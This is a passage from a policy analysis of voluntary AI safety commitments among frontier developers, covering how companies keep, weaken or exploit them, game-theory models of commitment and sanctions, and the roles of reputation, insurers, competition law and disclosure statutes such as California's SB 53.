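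Evaluators could reveal such a fact without meaning to. Suppose METR learns at Alder that an unusual kind of training data produces large gains. If it then asks whether Birch has tried the same kind of data, the question gives Birch a hint. METR could avoid this by asking every developer the same fixed list of questions, but then it couldn't pursue anything unexpected. It could also assign separate teams to Alder and Birch and forbid them to discuss their work with each other. That would protect Alder's secrets better, but neither team would know whether the two companies measured progress in the same way.

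That knowledge would be very useful if Alder and Birch had agreed to slow down. An evaluator with access to both could run the same tests on their internal models and tell each only whether the other had kept to the agreed pace. Birch would not need to see Alder's data, or even its exact score. Both developers would have to permit the comparison, though, and one that trusted the evaluator with its secrets might still object to a rival benefiting from them.

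Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has yet announced such an arrangement. Their evaluators report to the company they examine and publish what its terms allow, so a rival learns roughly as much as any other reader.

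## Do voluntary arrangements last, and how are they exploited?

An embedded evaluator can stay only as long as the developer allows. AI companies have made voluntary promises since 2023, and researchers have checked how well the companies kept them.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House. They promised, for example, to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights and report publicly on what their models can and can't do. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Nobody was assigned to check whether the companies kept the commitments, and there was no penalty for breaking them.

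Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for the answers in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. On average, a company could show that it had done 53% of what it promised. OpenAI did best, with 25 of the 30, and Apple worst, with 4. The lowest average, 17%, was for protecting model weights, where 11 companies showed nothing at all. (One passage of the paper gives 22.9%, but the individual scores it reports are too low for that.)

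A missing answer doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, and a company may have good reason to keep its security measures secret. The promises were also so vague that the two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of the answers. High scores can also mislead. Fourteen companies got full marks for labeling AI-generated images and sound, many because they made no models that produce either. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but they presumably would have done that anyway to sell them.

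The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The first companies to sign also did better than those that signed later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the scores may reflect how careful the companies already were more than any effect of the commitments.

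Companies made a more specific promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They agreed to publish safety frameworks stating the thresholds at which they would consider risks intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds. Twenty companies eventually signed. According to the law firm Freshfields, they were to publish their thresholds before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

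METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed 12 published frameworks in December 2025. Six signatories had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts all eight of these signatories, including all three from China, as having failed to honor the commitment.

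A company can publish a framework and still promise little in it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, so most could promise far more without inventing anything.

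xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks during the study, and both lost points. In February 2025, xAI had promised outside tests of its safeguards. By August it was promising only that it "may" give outsiders fuller versions of its publications. Google DeepMind had described one threshold as AI that speeds up AI progress substantially, for instance by a factor of two, and later removed the number. Neither company gave a clear reason. Stelling and colleagues graded only the texts, so either company may be more careful in practice than its framework requires, or less.

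Companies also keep some of their promises. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them, by January 2027. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it reached the goal in October. Anthropic assessed its own success, but the goal was one it could have failed to meet.

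### Promises that depend on competitors

A company that keeps a demanding promise may fall behind rivals that made none, so several developers have written exceptions for this situation into their policies.

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that covers its most dangerous models, to allow it to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It reasoned that such a release would raise the risk for everyone and limit what OpenAI's safeguards could achieve. But OpenAI must first confirm that the release has happened and judge that lowering its requirements wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, remain more protective than the other developer, and share information that supports its claim to be more protective.

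Suppose Alder's safeguards score 80 points and Birch's score 50. If Birch releases a dangerous model, a rule like OpenAI's might let Alder lower its safeguards to 51. If Birch later drops to 40, Alder may drop to 41. Alder's safeguards remain stronger than Birch's, but Birch's level determines how far Alder can lower its own. Stelling and colleagues warn of this kind of decline. They also cite the Frontier Model Forum's reply that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage when others proceed with weaker safeguards.

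Other exceptions favor developers that are behind. Meta's threshold applied only to a model that would "uniquely enable" a particular threat. If the leader has already released a model that enables the threat, a laggard's model can't uniquely enable it, so this condition mostly restrains the leader.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* dropped the company's unconditional pledge, in place since 2023, not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The company argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also blamed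 a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

The new policy makes three commitments that depend on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic has to know | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic is ahead** | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
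| **Competitors are careful** | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To delay until it is at least as careful |
| **A competitor has a better safeguard** | Strong evidence that the safeguard works better and would cost Anthropic no more | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of these commitments requires Anthropic to delay if it has a close competitor that is careless, or if it can't tell how close or how careful its competitors are, which it concedes will often be the case. A secretive rival therefore leaves Anthropic free to continue, while one that proves it is far behind, or that its model is safe, could oblige Anthropic to hold back. Under such a policy, Birch's openness would lead to Alder's restraint instead of depending on it, but only if Alder judges the evidence honestly,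 because Birch can't enforce the policy.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI policy research organization GovAI, described an initial reaction that was "rather negative", but stressed that Anthropic wasn't lowering any safeguards it already had. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders thought the company had broken its commitments, and asked why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic couldn't. The new policy is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's promise in Seoul not to develop a model whose risks it couldn't keep below its thresholds. That promise made no exception for careless competitors. Unlike xAI and Google DeepMind, Anthropic explained its change at length.

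Anthropic has since paused, though no pledge required it to. By July, its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) said the company would "strongly consider pausing" in other situations too. In his second essay on pacing, on November 30, Amodei announced a delay. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reported that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January, at least six weeks later, and that no incident had prompted this. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* added that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models and would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for AI research.

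A six-week delay is a significant sacrifice when the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. But Anthropic chose the delay voluntarily and can end it whenever it wants, so competitors can't plan around it as they could around a commitment.

### Taking without giving

Voluntary arrangements can formally remain in place while some members exploit them. The simplest way is to collect what others disclose and offer nothing in return. The Seoul signatories without frameworks come close to this. They could read 12 other companies' frameworks and say they had signed, while revealing nothing about their own thresholds. But those frameworks were public, so companies outside the agreement could read them too.

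Free riding on confidential warnings would be more harmful, but it is much harder to detect. Wang and colleagues found that all 16 companies belonged to a forum for sharing information. Only seven could show that their forum shared information about risks, and only two could show that they shared non-public information with the government. The others may have shared in private or had nothing to share, so these figures can't be used to identify free riders.

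A developer with few safety staff is best placed to free-ride on warnings about jailbreaks, because it needs them most and finds the fewest itself. The developer with the most computing power has the advantage when research ideas are shared, because it can put an idea to use before the developer that revealed it.

A laggard can also take more than a leader meant to offer. One way is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one. Distillation has legitimate uses, such as making a smaller version of a company's own model, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to build competing models this way. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy customer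 could easily reach, so a provider has to connect the accounts to notice the copying. The evidence comes from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accused.

The less capable developer is better placed to copy a rival's model from its answers, because a leader has little to learn from a worse model. Defenses against copying can also hurt honest outsiders. Hiding a model's reasoning and closing suspicious accounts make it harder for a competitor or a researcher to test the model for safety.

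### Flattering reports and convenient limits

Developers can mislead each other without lying by reporting only their best results. In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 and advertised a high rank on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. The ranked version was an experimental one that Meta had tuned for conversation, not the model that the public could download. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a paper by Singh and colleagues published later that month, reported that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site before the release.

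Testing many variants raises a developer's best score even if no variant is better than the others. If 27 equally good models are each scored with a random error that is typically 10 points, the best score will be about 20 points too high on average. Readers could have corrected for this if they had known how many variants Meta tried, but Meta hadn't told them.

Rich developers can produce more results to choose from, and developers that are behind in capability have more reason to report only the best ones. Meta was both rich and behind at the time. Leading developers also report selectively when they want to look less advanced than they are. Anthropic's public statement that AI had not yet doubled its pace was true, but it left out a private estimate that the speedup was just below twofold.

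A developer can also exploit an arrangement by helping to write a common limit that restrains its rivals more than itself. For example, a safety requirement that costs every company $50 million a year takes 0.25% of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion, but 10% of the revenue of one that earns $500 million. The stronger developer is usually better placed to do this, because it can send more experts to the meetings and learns first what the next models can do. A weaker developer can try it too, by proposing a cap that the leader will reach first.

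The signatories of the White House Accord are still working out their common standards, so it is too early to say whom the standards will favor. Companies have changed their own limits before. In February 2026, Anthropic's threshold for automated research was a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. Under the July version, Anthropic's models cross the threshold if they could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic would also consider it crossed if progress were twice as fast as both the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest extended rate it has observed without such help. This second test also requires that automated research plausibly account for much of the doubling and that further acceleration seem likely.

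Anthropic said in its list of changes that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize", and that it wanted to capture the point where AI begins to improve itself dramatically. This is believable, since anyone would find that point hard to define. The revision also didn't put the company safely below its threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra concluded in the autumn that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer is defining a limit better as it learns more or moving the limit as it gets close. They have less reason to worry if someone outside the developer has to approve the change.

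### Leaving once ahead

A developer can also benefit from openness until it takes the lead and then stop sharing. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that intended to publish its research, when most of its competitors published theirs. Its GPT models use the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it kept the model's size, training data and methods secret, citing competition and safety.

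OpenAI had signed no agreement to keep publishing, and by 2023 safety was a serious reason to stop. Still, it had benefited from other developers' publications while it was catching up, and it stopped publishing when it had the most to lose by continuing. Google and others then became more secretive too, so OpenAI lost some of the research it had been getting for free.

The stronger developer can more easily leave a voluntary arrangement because it can do without what the others know. Anthropic's new policy is meant to reverse this by making the company's promise to delay strictest when it is ahead. But Anthropic decides for itself whether its lead is significant, and a company that doesn't want to delay can point to a competitor that might soon catch up.

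### When do safety commitments spread?

Sanctions could make exploitation less attractive and might persuade developers to commit in the first place. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues tested this in a model of an AI race in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021). Two developers compete for a large prize. In each round, a developer can work safely, at a cost of 1 and a speed of 1, or unsafely, at no cost and a speed of 1.5. A developer that always works unsafely may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has earned.

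With the paper's standard numbers and a 60% risk of disaster, a developer's average payoff per round is:

| | The other works safely | The other works unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer works safely** | 51 | 0.6 |
| **Developer works unsafely** | 61 | 31 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. More generally, each developer's interest conflicts with the group's when the risk is between about 33% and 78%. Above that range, developers tend to choose safety without any agreement. Below it, they earn more if all of them take the risk.

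Han and colleagues let developers agree in advance to work safely. An agreement takes effect only if both sides join, and it allows a sanction against a side that breaks it. There are five strategies:

- refuse to commit, but always work safely;
- refuse to commit, and always work unsafely;
- commit, then cheat by working unsafely;
- commit and work safely if the other side also commits, but never punish a cheater;
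- do the same and also punish cheaters.

The model has 100 developers that tend to copy whoever is earning more and occasionally try another strategy at random. When the risk is low, most work unsafely and refuse to commit. In the lower part of the middle range of risk, developers that commit and punish become the most common. When the risk is higher still, most work safely without committing.

Commitment spreads in the middle range because committed developers work safely only with each other. A developer that openly refuses to commit would get 61 against one that is always safe, but it gets only 31 against a committed developer, because the committed developer then works unsafely too. Two committed developers get 51 each, minus a small amount for making the agreement. They get more than developers that refuse, so others copy them.

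A cheater is more dangerous because it signs the agreement and then takes the payoff of 61. The sanction deters it by reducing its speed, from 1.5 to 0.5 in the main example. If punishing slows the other developer by 0.3, that developer still moves at 0.7, faster than the cheater. If punishing slows it by 1, it stops and the cheater wins. Han and colleagues find that cheaters can survive when punishing slows the punisher this much. An outside institution can punish instead, with similar results, though a weaker sanction leads to less safety in the middle range.

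The model offers some support for Anthropic's change of policy. A developer that is safe whatever its rivals do gets 0.6 against an unsafe one, so others have little reason to copy it. A developer that is safe only with committed partners does much better. But in the model, everyone can see who has committed and who has cheated, whereas Anthropic has to judge its competitors from incomplete evidence and cannot punish a competitor that misleads it.

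This analysis also assumes that the developers are equally strong. Suppose instead that Alder can work unsafely at a speed of 3, while Birch can work at 1 safely or 1.5 by cheating. A sanction that takes away 1 leaves Alder at 2, still twice as fast as a safe Birch, so Birch can't deter it. The same sanction would slow a cheating Birch to 0.5, half its safe speed. Equal penalties therefore restrain the weaker developer more.

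Han and colleagues present the freedom to refuse as an advantage, because punishing all unsafe work would discourage useful innovation when the risk is low. This conclusion depends on the model's assumption that a disaster costs a developer only its own earnings, which is why a 30% chance of disaster can count as low. If a disaster also harmed the public, the range of risks at which developers should be free to refuse would be much smaller.

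### Reputation, staff and insurers

Most voluntary promises rely on reputation, not on a penalty that would slow a developer down. Reputation works only if people notice a breach and care about it. The eight signatories without proper frameworks broke a public promise with a clear deadline, and most were still in breach ten months later. Nearly all the best-known developers, by contrast, had published something. This suggests that reputation puts more pressure on companies that journalists and researchers watch closely, which tend to be the leaders.

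Recruitment may be a stronger pressure, because developers compete for a small number of researchers. Amodei, quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He writes that once a few have done so, other companies almost always become more interested in those practices. Mowshowitz likes the idea but points out that candidates who want a job at Anthropic have reason to praise its practices. Competitors may therefore overestimate how much recruits care about them.

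Employees can also make a breach public. When Jan Leike resigned as a head of safety research at OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". The same month, Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees risked losing shares they had already earned if they didn't sign an agreement never to criticize the company. OpenAI then said it would not enforce those agreements. The agreements had discouraged employees from speaking publicly, which is the one check that doesn't require the company to grant access, because employees already know what happens inside.

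Only four of the 12 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded, those of Anthropic, G42, Microsoft and xAI, did well on protecting staff who report breaches. Anthropic lets employees report anonymously and promises not to use agreements that stop them from raising safety concerns in public. In July 2026, however, it changed who must receive its full risk reports from all regular-clearance staff to at least 200 employees, citing the company's growth and the sensitivity of some information. This protects secrets better, but fewer people can notice when the public version leaves out something important.

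Customers and investors could reward careful companies if they knew which ones were careful. Anthropic's shares jumped after it announced that it would delay a model's release, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Investors therefore don't always punish restraint, but we can't tell from one day's trading why they bought. Some may have valued the extra safety, while others may have expected lower spending or a better product.

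An insurer has more reason than most customers to examine the evidence, because it pays if something goes wrong. Suppose a developer wants insurance for $1 billion of damage. If the insurer puts the chance of such a claim at 2% a year, it has to charge at least $20 million a year. If the developer can prove in private that the chance is 1%, the minimum falls to $10 million. The insurer doesn't have to publish the evidence, so the developer can get a lower premium without helping its rivals.

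Insurers have few past AI disasters from which to estimate these odds, though, and some have tried to exclude AI from their ordinary policies instead. An insurer also never pays more than the policy's limit, so the premium reflects only the first billion dollars of damage and gives developers little reason to prevent the very largest disasters.

### Competition law as barrier and shelter

American competition law makes some voluntary arrangements risky. The Sherman Act forbids companies from making agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some of these agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal without considering whether they have benefits. They judge most others by weighing the benefits for competition against the harm.

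*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) considers a joint pause one of the hardest cases. Developers might agree to stop work when one of them finds a dangerous capability and to resume when they have adequate safeguards. This could be the most useful safety agreement available, but it limits what competitors produce, as a cartel does. OpenAI's charter raises a similar problem. The company promised that if another safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. Only stopping might count as OpenAI's own decision, but assisting a rival requires the rival's consent, which could make the arrangement an agreement.

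Anthropic's delay in November carries little legal risk because the company acted alone. Restraint by a single developer carries the least legal risk, but it is also the least likely to last because the other developers may catch up.

Even a legal agreement can seem too risky if the companies aren't sure it is legal. Felstead suggests that this uncertainty may be why Anthropic and OpenAI tested only each other's released models in 2025. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission had added to the uncertainty in December 2024 by withdrawing their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. It probably deters small developers more, since they have less money for lawyers and damages.

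Felstead proposes several remedies that build on existing law:

- **Joint research.** A law on cooperative research already tells courts to weigh the benefits of joint projects, and it can limit damages to the actual harm instead of three times the harm. It excludes agreements to restrict output, so Congress would have to add an exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger.
- **Warnings.** In 2015, Congress exempted the exchange of information about cyber threats from competition law. It could do the same for the risks of frontier models.
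- **Guidance.** The two agencies could publish new guidelines that protect safety research, or the Department of Justice could review a proposed agreement in advance.

An exemption for warnings seems safest, because customers lose little when competitors tell each other about a flaw. An exemption for pauses could hide a cartel, since a leading developer might welcome a lawful agreement that stops others from catching up. Felstead would therefore allow such pauses only for a limited time and under a transparent process that others can review.

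### When disclosure becomes compulsory

The law can also hold developers to their promises. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Stelling and colleagues report that a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation.

A $1 million fine is small for a large developer. Suppose that a company would earn $100 million by breaking its framework and that the fine is all it could lose. Under the inspection game formula, the chance of detection would have to be at least 100/101, or about 99%, to deter the company. The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue for developers of general-purpose models. A company with revenue of $20 billion could therefore be fined up to $600 million, and at that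 maximum a chance of detection of about 14% would be enough to deter it.

A law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises also gives them a reason to promise less. A developer can hardly violate its framework if it writes that it "may", rather than "will", let outsiders test its safeguards. California requires companies to explain important changes to their frameworks, which would have covered the revisions that xAI and Google DeepMind left unexplained. This requirement makes it visible when a company weakens its commitments but doesn't prevent it from doing so. The EU relies less on companies' own wording. Developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which sets out what their frameworks must contain. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, but it still has to comply with the Act.

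Both systems also make developers report serious incidents. In California, the normal deadline is 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline and takes effect in January 2027. A developer therefore can't hide a serious incident from the authorities just because its competitors would hide theirs. But the reports go to the government, so a rival may not learn enough from them to fix the same flaw in its own model.

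These laws treat unequal developers differently. California's duty to publish a framework applies only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. This spares small companies the expense, but it also lets them read what the leaders must publish without revealing as much themselves. A laggard that belongs to a large corporate group doesn't get this advantage, because the group's revenue counts toward the threshold.

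Governments can also investigate companies and sue them, as California sued OpenAI in November 2026. A court can order a company to hand over documents it would never show an evaluator. That gives companies a reason to be honest in public, but it may also make them write less down and tell each other less.

Amodei now wants federal law to go much further. Under his proposal, as Mathur describes it, regulators could block a model's training and its use inside the company, as well as its release, if they considered the risk unacceptable. A rich developer can pay a fine and keep the lead it gained by cheating, but an order to stop training would take away some of that lead. The sanction in Han and colleagues' model deters cheaters in the same way.
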